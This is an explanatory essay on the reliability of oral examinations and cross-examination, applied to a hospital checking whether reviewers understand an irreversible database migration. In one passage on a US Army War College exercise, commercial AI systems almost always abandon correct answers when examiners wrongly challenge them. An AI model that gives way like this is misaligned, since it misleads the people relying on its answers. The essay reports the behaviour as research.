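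Leading questions, which suggest their own answer, didn't make people significantly less accurate than simple questions did. In a second experiment with 352 people, all the leading questions suggested something false, yet people answered them more accurately than simple ones, perhaps because they had become suspicious. In both experiments, people were less accurate on questions containing "not" than on simple ones, because a yes or no to such questions can be ambiguous. If an examiner asks, "Is it not right that the freeze stops every order?", a reviewer who knows all about the handhelds could say either yes or no and mean the same thing.

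These people answered on a screen with no barrister present, so they may have found it unusually easy to resist a suggestion. The results are a reason not to blame every leading question, but they don't show that leading questions from a lawyer in person are harmless.

### Testing an answer and pressing for another

In the police-station experiment, the interviewer challenged every answer, so a challenge gave the child no information about which answers were wrong. An examiner can avoid this by asking questions that test an answer instead of pressing for a different one. Testing gives the person something to work out, while pressing mainly shows them which answer the examiner would prefer.

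Suppose the hospital's reviewer has said, correctly, that a handheld which was offline during the freeze will send its orders to the old database. The examiner could continue in either of these ways:

- **Testing:** "What would you change in the plan so that those orders reached the new database?"
- **Pressing:** "But these are modern devices. Surely they'd find the new database by themselves, wouldn't they?"

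The reviewer has to use what they know to answer the testing question. They might suggest setting up the old database to forward late orders. Someone who had only memorized the sentence about handhelds would have trouble coming up with that.

A reviewer's response to being pressed is much harder to interpret. A reviewer who gives in may not understand the plan, but they may also be polite or tired, or think the examiner knows more about handhelds than they do. One who doesn't change their answer may understand the plan or may just be stubborn.

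The wording of a question doesn't settle which kind it is. The examiner who told the reviewer about offline handhelds was also trying to change an answer, the claim that no order could go astray. But the handhelds contradicted that claim, so the reviewer had a reason to change it. "Are you quite sure about that?" contradicts nothing, and an examiner could ask it just as easily after a right answer as after a wrong one. A fairly good check for examiners is whether the challenge would work equally well against the opposite answer. If it would, it is probably pressure.

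Real cross-examiners both test witnesses and pressure them, and experiments with fixed scripts may exaggerate the pressure. Zajac and colleagues describe a study in which an experimenter interviewed 12 young children suggestively about a harmless event, and experienced trial lawyers then asked them unscripted questions. Many of the children who had come to believe false things gave accurate answers under cross-examination. The overall improvement wasn't statistically significant, though with 12 children only a very large improvement would have been. Still, the study whose questions depended most on the children's answers also had the most encouraging result.

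The hospital may sometimes want to know whether a reviewer can stand up to pressure, for instance from a manager who wants the switch done by Friday. That is reasonable, but resisting pressure is different from understanding, so the hospital should judge the two separately. If a reviewer has changed a correct answer after an insistent question, the police-station experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is to have someone else ask the original question again later, in a neutral tone.

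### Why sincere mistakes survive

Epstein, who has worked as a defence lawyer on mistaken-identification cases, argues that cross-examination is a tool for exposing liars and that courts are wrong to expect it to expose honest mistakes. Epstein draws on the historian John Langbein, who traced the rise of cross-examination in English criminal trials to the 1730s. At that time the authorities paid rewards to people whose evidence helped convict felons, and excused criminals who testified against their accomplices. Both practices gave witnesses reasons to lie, and judges began to let defence lawyers question them.

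Cross-examination can't expose a lie when an eyewitness sincerely identifies the wrong person. Wigmore's other use for cross-examination doesn't help much either, because it depends on facts that the witness knows. Witnesses usually don't know that fear made their memory worse, or that they spent most of the robbery looking at the gun. If a lawyer suggests that stress may have distorted their memory, witnesses are likely to reply that they will never forget that face. The jury may well agree, since many people think that stress or the sight of a weapon improves memory.

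Cross-examination can expose real weaknesses in mistaken testimony without stopping a jury from believing it. Jennifer Thompson identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had assaulted her. In cross-examination, the defence lawyer established that she hadn't been wearing her glasses and that she had at first picked out two men who looked like her attacker. The jury convicted Cotton anyway, and DNA evidence later cleared him.

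Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022) studied this problem in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*. They showed 128 students a video of a man swapping bags at an airport, then asked them to pick him out from a set of photographs. For some students the set didn't include him, so they could only choose the wrong person. Half of the students were then told, "Good job! You got the guy." Such praise makes witnesses more confident, including those who are wrong.

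Each student then testified on video and answered cross-examination questions. The questioner asked whether anyone had commented on their choice and, if so, whether the comment might have affected what they said about how certain they were, how well they saw the man and how much attention they paid. All 64 students who had received praise said so, and 59 eventually accepted that it might have influenced them.

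Another 128 people each watched four of these witnesses and judged whether each witness had picked the right man. Only half of the viewers saw the cross-examination.

| Witnesses | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|
| No praise, no cross-examination shown | 66% | 36% |
| No praise, cross-examination shown | 75% | 30% |
| Praise, no cross-examination shown | 64% | 53% |
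| Praise, cross-examination shown | 72% | 61% |

Among witnesses who had received praise, people were only 11 percentage points more likely to believe accurate ones than mistaken ones, with or without cross-examination. Among witnesses who hadn't, the gap was 30 points without cross-examination and 45 with it, but none of the effects of cross-examination was large enough to rule out chance. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that people may not have realised how damaging the praise was. If so, cross-examination brought out the right facts, but people didn't know how to use them to judge the testimony.

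Cross-examination may sometimes help. The questions above followed a script and concerned the praise, so nobody pressed the witnesses on what the man or his bag looked like. Lebensfeld and Smalarz also report a 1979 experiment by Wells and colleagues with a different result. Half the witnesses got undemanding open questions. The rest got questions designed to bring out contradictions, including some that assumed something false, such as that the culprit had worn a jacket. People who saw the tougher questioning were better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. A question about a non-existent jacket is leading, but it also tests the witness, who can compare it with what they saw.

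#### A reviewer who sincerely believes they understand

Like Thompson, a reviewer under the illusion of explanatory depth is sincere. If the examiner gets the reviewer to admit that they read the plan quickly, late on a Friday, the hospital may be in the same position as the people who heard witnesses admit they had been praised. It will have a reason for doubt but won't know whether the reviewer understands the plan.

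But an examiner can test a reviewer's mistake directly, because it is about what the reviewer can do, whereas a witness's mistake is about a past event that can't be observed again. A reviewer who sincerely believes they understand the plan will still reveal the gap if they can't work out where a stray order goes. So Epstein's point is a good objection to asking reviewers how sure they are, but a much weaker one to asking them to reason about the plan.

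The objection regains its force when neither the reviewer nor the examiner knows the relevant fact, such as that handhelds store orders.

These experiments all used eyewitnesses, so their results carry over only loosely; expert witnesses would be a closer comparison. Zajac and colleagues mention that experts and police officers also find cross-examination stressful and confusing, and that experts can read plenty of advice on how to answer calmly and confidently. This suggests that practice at being questioned is part of what makes an expert look good to a jury, though it doesn't show how often juries mistake that practice for expertise.

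### What lawyers may do to prepare a witness

English lawyers may prepare witnesses for the experience of cross-examination but not for questions about their own evidence. The main authority is *R v Momodou*, a 2005 case about violent disorder in a detention centre, in which some witnesses were trained before the trial. According to isurv's *R v Momodou*, the Court of Appeal warned that such training might affect the accuracy of evidence, especially if it used facts similar to those of the real case. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) explains that coaching witnesses, which means suggesting what their evidence should be, is always forbidden. Training in how to give evidence is allowed on certain conditions, including that the trainers know nothing about the case.

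*Court warns of witness coaching by AI*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that witnesses can practise being cross-examined as long as the practice doesn't touch on their actual evidence. The Bar Council's *Witness Preparation* (2005, last reviewed in November 2025) covers expert witnesses as well as witnesses of fact. Barristers may still discuss a case in detail with their own clients, including the client's response to claims the other side will probably make. The magazine Counsel describes this as the difference between exploring evidence and rehearsing it, though the two must sometimes be hard to tell apart in a long meeting.

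American lawyers have much more freedom before the trial. The US Supreme Court's *Villarreal v. Texas* (2026) allows a defence lawyer to rehearse a client's testimony before the client takes the stand, but lets a judge forbid them from working on the testimony once it has begun. A 24-hour break interrupted David Villarreal's testimony at his murder trial. The judge let him talk to his lawyers about matters such as sentencing, but told the lawyers not to "manage" his testimony. The Supreme Court upheld this order because advice given partway through could help a witness adjust the rest of the story to what has already gone wrong. Justice Alito added that a lawyer couldn't pass notes to a defendant on the stand or speak to them through an earpiece, and that a break shouldn't fundamentally change this.

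The English rules are meant to protect the witness's memory, while the American rules are meant mainly to protect the cross-examination.

There is some evidence for the English worry. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1981 experiment in which people saw a staged theft and tried to identify the thief. Half of them then met a "prosecutor", who told them to rehearse their answers because the other side would try to discredit them. Among those who had picked the wrong person, the briefed witnesses were significantly more confident under cross-examination than the others. In a 1996 study, repeated questions about a classroom incident made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

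Rehearsing one's answers is different from getting used to the format of cross-examination. In *Evidence in Court*, Wheatcroft and Ellison studied how familiarisation and styles of cross-examination affected the accuracy of 60 mock witnesses. Accuracy is the right measure because practice, as with mock orals, may make a mistaken witness more convincing without making them more accurate.

In the English case *R v FGD* (2026), a complainant had asked an AI system for help before her cross-examination. The judgment, published by the National Archives, describes several pages of output containing 24 "highly pertinent questions", each with a suggested answer. The defence argued that cross-examination could no longer separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's, and the trial judge halted the case.

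The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge. According to Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*, Lady Justice May pointed out that human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no complete record. The witness's use of AI had left a full record, which the jury could read. The Law Gazette adds that the complainant had recorded her main evidence soon after reporting the incident to the police, so the jury could see what she had said before she asked for any help.

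The English ban on discussing the real evidence wouldn't suit the hospital's reviewer, who is supposed to learn about the plan from other people and should be free to ask an engineer how the freeze works. The ban is meant for witnesses, who are supposed to report only what they saw, so anything they pick up from a lawyer contaminates their testimony. The American arrangement fits the reviewer better, since it would let them discuss the plan with anyone beforehand and then require them to answer alone.

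The hospital could also borrow the idea of a record from *R v FGD*. A reviewer who used an AI system to prepare would hand over the whole exchange before the session. If it contained a question about offline handhelds and a model answer, the examiner would know to ask about something else.

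## How reliable oral examinations are

A reviewer who passes one session of questioning might fail another with a different examiner and different questions. The hospital needs to know how often this would happen before it lets a single session decide who may approve an irreversible step. Most of the evidence comes from medical education. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005) note in *Assessing professional competence* that people often treat 0.80 as the minimum acceptable reliability and expect a higher value for licensing examinations.

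### Where differences in marks come from

Generalizability theory is a method for finding out why marks differ. Suppose an examiner gives two reviewers these marks out of ten:

| | Handhelds | Backups | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 9 | 7 |

The two reviewers are equally good overall, and the two problems are equally hard. The marks differ only because A happens to know about handhelds and B about backups. An examiner with time for only one problem would have judged one reviewer far better than the other.

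A person's performance on one problem only weakly predicts their performance on the next, which researchers call content specificity. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth consider it the main obstacle to reliable marks, because competence depends heavily on the subject.

Real marks mix several such effects. The theory treats each mark as the overall average plus an amount for the person, an amount for the problem, an amount for the examiner, and further amounts for their combinations, such as an examiner who is harsh with one particular person. Researchers then estimate the variance of each amount, a measure of how widely it spreads. Reliability is the person's share:

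$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{person variance}}{\text{person variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

What counts as error depends on what the marks are used to decide. If a school is ranking students for a prize, a problem that is equally hard for all of them does no harm, because it lowers every mark alike. But the same problem can fail a student who deserved to pass when the school is using a pass mark. The hospital faces this risk because it has to pass or fail each reviewer, not rank them.

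### A worked example with 37 medical students

Sabqat and colleagues applied the theory to a viva they designed in Pakistan, the Structured Comprehensive Oral Problem-based Examination (SCOPE). Four examiners questioned 37 final-year students in surgery. Each student had one examiner and two problems. Each problem carried 5 marks for recall and 20 for application, so the viva was marked out of 50, and the average score was about 24.

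They converted the marks to percentages and estimated these variances:

| Source of difference | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 180.5 | 48% |
| Problem | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Category (recall or application) | 24.1 | 6% |
| Student × problem | 56.5 | 15% |
| Student × category | 39.4 | 10% |
| Problem × category | 0 | 0% |
| Student × problem × category | 74.3 | 20% |

Averaging over several marks reduces the error. Each student faced two problems, so the student × problem variance counts half. Two problems with two categories make four marks, so the last row counts a quarter. For ranking students, Sabqat and colleagues counted only these two rows as error:

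$$\frac{56.5}{2} + \frac{74.3}{4} = 46.8, \qquad \frac{180.5}{180.5 + 46.8} = 0.794$$

They report 0.793, which differs only by rounding. For pass-or-fail decisions they added half of the problem, category and student × category variances, which brings the error to 78.7:

$$\frac{180.5}{180.5 + 78.7} = 0.696$$

The ranking figure is probably too high because it leaves out the student × category row. That row measures how students differ in their relative strengths, such as recalling well but applying badly, and these differences affect who ranks higher. Sabqat and colleagues leave it out because every student faced the same categories, but that only cancels differences shared by all students, such as application being harder than recall for everyone. Including the row raises the error to 66.5 and lowers the reliability to 0.73.

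A reliability of 0.73 fits Sabqat and colleagues' own assumptions better than 0.81, because they also calculate the reliability with four categories, which treats recall and application as a sample from a wider set. The figure would be 0.81 if recall and application were the only categories that mattered, since a student's particular strength in one of them would then be part of what the viva should measure.

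For pass-or-fail decisions, they put the typical error at 4.3 marks out of 50. A student who scored 25 could therefore plausibly deserve anything from about 17 to 33. If marks follow a bell curve and about half the students pass each time, the share who would get the same result in two sittings is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the reliability. At 0.696 this comes to about 75%. Tossing a coin for each student would give 50%.

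Even that may be generous, because the study couldn't measure differences between examiners. Only one examiner marked each student, and a lenient one would raise both of a student's marks, which makes the student look able. The effect ends up in the "student" row. If a sixth of that row were really due to examiners, the published ranking figure of 0.79 would fall to 0.66. (How much examiners do differ in severity is a separate question.)

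The tiny variance for problems is also easy to misread. Examiners invented new problems for each student, so this row only compares everyone's first problem with everyone's second, which were about equally hard on average (12.2 and 11.7 marks out of 25). A student who got two unusually hard problems would look like a weak student.

The published figures also imply that students' marks on their two problems correlated at about 0.66. That is higher than content specificity would suggest, but the same examiner marked both problems, and a good first answer may have made the second seem better.

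### What more problems buy

Sabqat and colleagues used the same variances to predict the reliability of longer vivas. The middle column below shows their ranking figures with the missing student × category row included.

| Problems per student | Ranking, as published | Ranking, with the missing row | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.73 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.81 | 0.766 |
| 6 | 0.920 | 0.84 | 0.792 |
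| 8 | 0.939 | 0.85 | 0.806 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.86 | 0.815 |

For pass-or-fail decisions, going from two problems to four improves reliability more than going from four to ten. A viva needs eight problems to reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.80, and no number of problems would raise it beyond about 0.85, because adding problems doesn't address the difference between recall and application. Sabqat and colleagues recommend more problems as the best remedy, especially for pass-or-fail decisions, but in their own figures two problems with four categories reach 0.771, slightly better than four problems with two categories. It is harder to say what the extra categories would be, though examiners might, for example, separately mark whether a student can find the flaw in a proposed treatment.

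These predictions also depend on who takes the viva. If the variance between the students had been half as large, the same questions and the same errors would have given a ranking figure of 0.66 instead of 0.79. Candidates for the American Board of Surgery's oral examination have all passed a written one, so they are probably more alike than a class of students and harder to tell apart reliably.

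### The case for structure

Many researchers think vivas need more structure to be reliable. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues reviewed 102 studies and concluded that structured vivas are consistently more reliable than traditional ones. The usual measure in these studies is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how consistently the parts of one examination rank the same candidates. Alpha ranged from 0.52 to 0.99, with a median of 0.75 for structured examinations.

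Alpha is limited evidence because an examiner who likes a candidate may mark all of that candidate's answers generously, which raises alpha without making the marks more accurate. Alpha also doesn't measure whether another examiner would have agreed. Only 15 of the 102 studies reported how well examiners agreed, and the values ranged from 0.47 to 0.82.

*Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023), an earlier review of 24 studies, includes some direct comparisons of structured and conventional vivas. In one, alpha was 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a conventional one. In another, by Tutton and Glasgow in 1989, reliability was 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without. Marks from structured vivas also correlated more strongly with marks on a written theory examination (0.44) than marks from traditional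 vivas did (0.20).

Abuzied and Nabag recommend converting all traditional vivas into structured ones, but that goes further than their evidence. They excluded studies of traditional vivas from their search, so their comparisons come only from research on structured ones. Too few studies reported reliability for them to calculate an overall figure, and the only result they could combine was that about 80% of students found structured vivas acceptable. Tutton and Glasgow's improvement also came from structuring the marking, which an examiner can do while asking follow-up questions freely.

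Research on Norwegian schools shows how much oral examinations can vary between pupils when they have little structure. Brownlie's *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* describes a study in which the discussion after a pupil's presentation lasted from 7 to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, some pupils got fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50, even with the same examiners. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public Defence* (2024), which summarises Marte Søve Syverud's doctoral thesis on such examinations, reports that examiners also tested some pupils on a narrower part of the subject than others.

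Pupils' ages may explain some of the variation in time. Skovholt and Jorde (2023), in *Agendasøkende spørsmål i muntlig eksamen*, report that these conversations take about 10 minutes with 15-year-olds and about 20 with 18-year-olds, so a study that included both would find a wide range. Age is less likely to explain the variation in the number of questions, since that number varied with the same examiners. But a pupil who talks at length may need fewer questions, so the count alone doesn't show that anyone got the wrong mark.

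### The case for wider sampling

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that reliability comes from sampling widely across problems and examiners, and depends little on standardisation. Their main example is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical students move through a series of short stations, usually with a different patient and examiner at each. Medical schools introduced it as an objective replacement for unreliable vivas, but later research found that its reliability depended on having enough stations, which generally takes several hours. Short stations leave time to test more problems, and several examiners contribute to each student's overall mark.

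To support this, they compare how reliable different methods are for the same testing time:

| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Long examination on a real patient | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Short follow-up oral on a patient the examiner saw the candidate treat | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
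| Written patient simulation | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The oral examination is almost as reliable as the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) after an hour of testing, and equally reliable after two. The short follow-up oral is the most reliable method, although it is one of the less standardised, and the written simulation is less reliable than any of the oral methods. If standardisation mattered most, this order should be nearly reversed.

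But van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading the table too strictly, because each row comes from a single study and the studies had different designs. The row for oral examinations comes from a 1987 chapter by Swanson. So the table is good evidence that an unstandardised examination can be reliable, but poor evidence about which method is best.

Results from a South African examination for specialist physicians also support their view. In *Are specialist certification examinations a reliable measure of physician competence?*, Burch, Norman and colleagues (2008) found that the examination's parts had reliabilities of 0.58 to 0.64, while the whole examination reached 0.72. They calculated that either adding patient encounters or weighting all the parts equally would raise the overall reliability to 0.8.

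Oral exams in Danish schools sample the curriculum much more narrowly. Isager (2020), in *Konstrukt, generalisering og held ved mundtlige eksaminer i gymnasiet*, describes how upper secondary students depend on luck in two selections, first of the subject and then of the theme within it. Broad conclusions about their knowledge of the curriculum are then drawn from a single performance. Standardising the questions on a theme wouldn't help a student who knew every theme except the one selected.

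#### A direct comparison

*Enhancing medical assessment strategies* (2025) compares the two formats on the same 151 first-year students. Each student saw two examiners separately. Students spent five minutes with each examiner answering questions from a card and five minutes answering whatever the examiner chose to ask.

Examiners did not agree closely in either format. The coefficient for their agreement was 0.511 for the structured part, 0.551 for the traditional part and 0.591 for the two combined. These figures seem to describe the average of two examiners' marks. The plain correlations between one examiner's marks and the other's were lower, at 0.42, 0.46 and 0.50.

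The small advantage for the traditional format could easily be chance. The correlation for the structured format also varied widely, from 0.16 for one pair of examiners to 0.55 for the other. Because the two examiners in each pair asked different questions, we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from the questions rather than the examiners. Still, the cards clearly didn't make five minutes of questioning reliable.

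The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because structured vivas often cover more topics. Each card had eight questions on different matters, while an examiner without a card might spend all five minutes on one disease. Comparisons of structured and traditional vivas therefore often also compare broad coverage with narrow coverage. An examiner could get much of the benefit of structure by working from a list of areas to cover and composing the questions on the spot, as SCOPE examiners do.

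Too much structure also makes an examination less informative. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth cite research in which examiners' overall ratings reflected expertise better than detailed checklists did. They warn that breaking a complex ability into small pieces can trivialise it. The hospital could write a repeatable test of whether reviewers know how long the freeze lasts, but it would learn little from the results.

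### Ten minutes of questioning

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when an examination gets longer or shorter. It follows from the definition of reliability given above. Suppose one hour of questioning has person variance $P$ and error variance $E$, so its reliability is $r = P/(P + E)$. With $k$ hours, the errors partly cancel out and their variance falls to $E/k$. The new reliability is

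$$r_k = \frac{P}{P + E/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With a reliability of 0.50 for one hour, ten minutes is one sixth as long, so $k = 1/6$:

$$r_k = \frac{0.5/6}{1 - (5/6)(0.5)} = \frac{0.083}{0.583} \approx 0.14$$

The table applies the formula to other lengths and shows the share of people who would get the same result twice if half passed each time.

| Length of questioning | Predicted reliability | Same result twice |
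|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.14 | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 0.33 | 61% |
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 0.67 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 0.80 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 0.89 | 85% |

The predictions for two, four and eight hours are close to the published 0.69, 0.82 and 0.90. (The published four-hour figure for multiple choice, 0.93, is probably a misprint, since the formula gives 0.87.)

Other evidence suggests that 0.14, which would make a ten-minute session barely better than tossing a coin, is too low. The five-minute vivas in the 2025 comparison had correlations of 0.42 and 0.46 between examiners, while the formula, starting from 0.50 for an hour, predicts 0.08 for five minutes. The students were first-years answering questions on one subject, biochemistry, so they probably varied more than Swanson's candidates and faced a narrower range of problems.

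Counting cases instead of minutes also gives a higher estimate of reliability. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that examinations needed about six to ten cases or examiners to reach 0.80. The formula then gives a single case a reliability of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. At seven minutes a case, as in the American surgery examination, six to ten cases would take between 42 and 70 minutes instead of four hours. The reliability of a ten-minute session is therefore uncertain, but all of these estimates are far below 0.80.

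The formula also assumes that extra time brings fresh problems and that errors in one part are unrelated to errors in the next. More time with the same examiner doesn't fully meet these assumptions. In the 2025 comparison, combining the two five-minute parts should have raised the correlation from about 0.44 to 0.61, but it reached only 0.50. One plausible reason is that examiners carried their impression of a student from one part into the other. If so, two ten-minute sessions with different examiners would be more reliable than one twenty-minute session.

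A short session can tell the hospital more if the aim is only to check whether a reviewer understands this one plan, because the plan raises far fewer problems than the whole of medicine and the session covers a larger share of them. Because of content specificity, the same session is much weaker evidence that someone is fit to approve plans in general. A reviewer who can trace a drug order from a handheld to the old database may be lost when the next plan is about the payroll.

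### Structured and unstructured job interviews

Employers have argued for decades about how structured interviews should be, and they can compare interview ratings with later job performance, a measure medical schools often don't have. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed this research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Structured interview ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

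The best-known earlier estimates, from 1998, put the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Researchers can observe the performance only of the people an employer hired. These people are more alike than the full pool of applicants, which lowers the observed correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. Their correction lowered both estimates but widened the gap between them.

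Unlike alpha, these figures measure validity. Structured interviewers were more consistent, and they were also better at picking people who would do well. But structured interviews usually combine several improvements, such as job-related questions, the same questions for everyone and a fixed scoring scale, and the averages don't show which of these helps. An unstructured job interview can drift into hobbies and holidays, while even an unstructured surgical viva is usually about surgery. The gap between structured and unstructured interviews therefore probably overstates what a viva would gain from giving every candidate the same questions.

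### Whether different questions are fair

When examiners ask follow-up questions, no two students take quite the same examination. Brownlie thinks examiners should follow up answers with agreed, consistent prompts, so that students have comparable opportunities to show what they have learned. Differences in questioning would matter even if the marks were fairly reliable on average, because a student who fails after a run of hard questions can't know whether the student who passed could have answered them.

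Students in the 2025 comparison had similar worries. They associated the structured format with fairness and complained that traditional examiners had "pet questions". But only 28% preferred the structured format, while 16% preferred the traditional one and 56% preferred a combination of the two.

The usual reply is that identical questions don't give people identical opportunities. One candidate may misunderstand a question that another finds clear, and a follow-up can correct the misunderstanding. Norway's education directorate, Udir, tells examiners to ask questions that let each pupil show the widest possible competence in the subject. Skovholt and Jorde quote its guidance that examiners should look for what a pupil knows, not what the pupil doesn't know. Udir also lets pupils choose whether to begin with a presentation, because presenting first makes some feel secure but prevents others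 from showing what they can do.

Whether pupils benefit from unscripted follow-up questions depends on how examiners use them. In *Managing students' insufficient answers in oral examinations*, Vonen, Solem and Skovholt (2022) found that when pupils couldn't answer, teachers either reworded the question and gave more information or moved on to something else. Rewording gave pupils another chance, though they didn't always use it well. Moving on spared them embarrassment but took away a chance to show what they knew.

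In 36 recorded examinations, Skovholt and Jorde found 12 cases where the teacher asked whether there was anything the pupil would like to say but hadn't had the chance to. Nine pupils declined, and in seven of those cases the examination ended within 35 seconds. Pupils may well have heard the question as a polite way of finishing. One teacher asked it about six minutes in, and that pupil accepted and kept talking. Only three pupils accepted, too few to show that timing made the difference, but an invitation at the end does little to make up for a narrow set of questions.

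A computer-adaptive test also gives people different questions, but its scores account for the questions' difficulty. In a viva, the examiner has to judge both the answer and the difficulty of a question they have just made up, so using different questions is harder to defend as fair than it is in an adaptive test.

The hospital's reviewers aren't competing with each other, which removes part of the problem. The hospital could require the examiner to cover the copy, the freeze and the deletion with everyone, and leave the follow-up questions free. It could also let anyone who fails try again with a different examiner. But a second attempt helps rehearsed reviewers as well as unlucky ones. If a rehearsed reviewer has a 30% chance of passing a short session, and the two results are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of passing to 51%. The second session should therefore be longer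 than the first and cover more of the plan.

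## How much depends on the examiner

The hospital may learn more from two short sessions with different examiners than from one long session. Davis and Karunathilake cite a 1987 study by Swanson in which oral examinations with four role-played cases had a reliability of 0.45 when one examiner handled all four cases, and 0.69 when each case had a new examiner. With eight cases and eight examiners, reliability was 0.82.

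These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the examiner's share. Let the variance between candidates be 1, the variance from examiners $E$ and the variance from cases $C$. Four cases average out the effect of the case, but the effect of the examiner averages out only if the examiner changes too. So

$$\frac{C}{4} + E = \frac{1}{0.45} - 1 = 1.22, \qquad \frac{C + E}{4} = \frac{1}{0.69} - 1 = 0.45$$

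which gives $E \approx 1.03$ and $C \approx 0.77$. (The same values predict 0.82 for eight cases and eight examiners, as published.) The examiner therefore affected the mark on a case about as much as the candidate's ability did. Part of this effect is general harshness or leniency, and part is the examiner's impression of a particular candidate.

An examiner has to know the subject well enough to notice that a fluent answer is wrong, find a question that exposes the gap, judge the reply, and avoid giving the answer away. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another.

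### Knowing the subject

Suppose the hospital's reviewer smoothly answers that offline handhelds are no problem because "they sync through the gateway". If the gateway still points to the old database, the answer is wrong, but an examiner who doesn't know that can only judge how it sounds.

Experts may also go by how an answer sounds. *Oral Exams what works and what does not* (Bax, 2014) describes a study in which six consultant psychiatrists examined 40 medical students. What the students said was not the main influence on the result, the examiners agreed poorly, and marks were related to how confident the students seemed. Confident students may also have known more, so the relationship doesn't prove that confidence earned them marks. The consultants presumably knew enough psychiatry to mark a student's answers, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have caused their poor agreement.

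### Ticking off points or finding the limit

In early 2026 the US Army War College gave its oral comprehensive examination, normally for senior officers, to four commercial AI systems that could hold a spoken conversation. Experienced faculty panels graded them with their usual scoring guide. The systems had no access to course materials, but all four passed and one got an A.

*Your Oral Exam Won't Save You* (2026), an account by one of the college's teachers, blames the questions. Most of them checked whether the candidate had mentioned the right theories and people, and the examiners often moved on once these came up. The account calls this coverage verification. One examiner explained that they weren't there "to play stump the chump". The alternative is boundary finding, in which the examiner keeps questioning until they reach the limit of what the candidate understands.

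The systems did worse when examiners pressed them. When an examiner wrongly challenged a correct answer, the systems almost always gave way. One system's opening answer took up a whole ten-minute slot, so the examiners could not ask anything else.

The British examination for general practitioners (family doctors) had a similar weakness. *Assessment of decision making* found that most oral examiners concentrated on the early stages of a decision, such as listing the options. A few skilled examiners got candidates to weigh the options and choose one. A candidate who has only learned the list can do well if the examiner doesn't ask for a choice.

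At the hospital, an examiner working from a checklist would want to hear about the copy, the 15-minute freeze and the irreversible deletion. An examiner looking for the limit of the reviewer's understanding would ask about the offline handheld and how to recover its orders. If the reviewer suggested forwarding late orders to the new database, the examiner could ask what happens if a nurse has noticed that an order is missing and entered it again. The patient might then get the drug twice. A reviewer who sees this risk understands the plan better than one who stops at forwarding, though both would have passed the checklist.

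Everyone eventually reaches a question they can't answer, so reaching one can't count as failure. A reviewer who doesn't know how the database arranges its files on disk may still understand enough to approve the move. The hospital should decide beforehand what an approver needs to be able to work out, and treat anything beyond that as extra information. The War College account recommends warning candidates that some questions may have no clean answer, which should also make the questioning less alarming.

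Looking for the limit of a reviewer's understanding takes time, and because of content specificity, an examiner who spends ten minutes on handhelds learns little about whether the reviewer understands the backups. A sensible compromise is to ask briefly about every stage of the plan, then follow up on one or two answers until the reviewer can explain no further. The examiner should choose which answers, since a reviewer would choose their best.

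I would be more careful with another of the account's recommendations.

The account calls challenging a candidate's correct answer the "single most discriminating move available", but gives no measurements from human candidates. A good counter-argument gives the candidate something to reason about, but the account also says to deliver it with confidence. A junior reviewer may give way to a confident senior colleague out of deference, as many witnesses did under cross-examination.

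### Experts who caught almost every cheat

The best-known evidence that skilled questioning works is *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014). As Jarrett (2014) describes the procedure in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, students took a difficult quiz for cash prizes, each with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The researcher then left the room, which gave the pair a chance to look at the answer sheet.

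In the first experiment, four of 33 students cheated. An expert interrogator interviewed each student for about four minutes, asking how they knew the answers they had got right, how someone might have cheated, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. All four cheats confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and the expert judged all 33 correctly. In the second experiment, five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews, each in their own style. They obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases that involved cheating, and judged 97.8% of all the interviews correctly.

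These accuracy rates are less impressive than they look. Someone who declared every student in the first experiment honest would have been right 88% of the time. In the second, someone who accused only those who confessed would have been right in 83 of 89 cases (93%), while the agents were right in 87. So the agents' skill lay mostly in getting confessions, and their judgement of everyone else added at most a few correct verdicts.

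Neither experiment included untrained questioners, so we can't tell how much of the success came from expertise. A student who knows that their partner is about to be interviewed has a good reason to confess to any questioner, trained or not. But questioning people in person isn't enough by itself. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers caught only 40% of liars and correctly believed 71% of truthful people.

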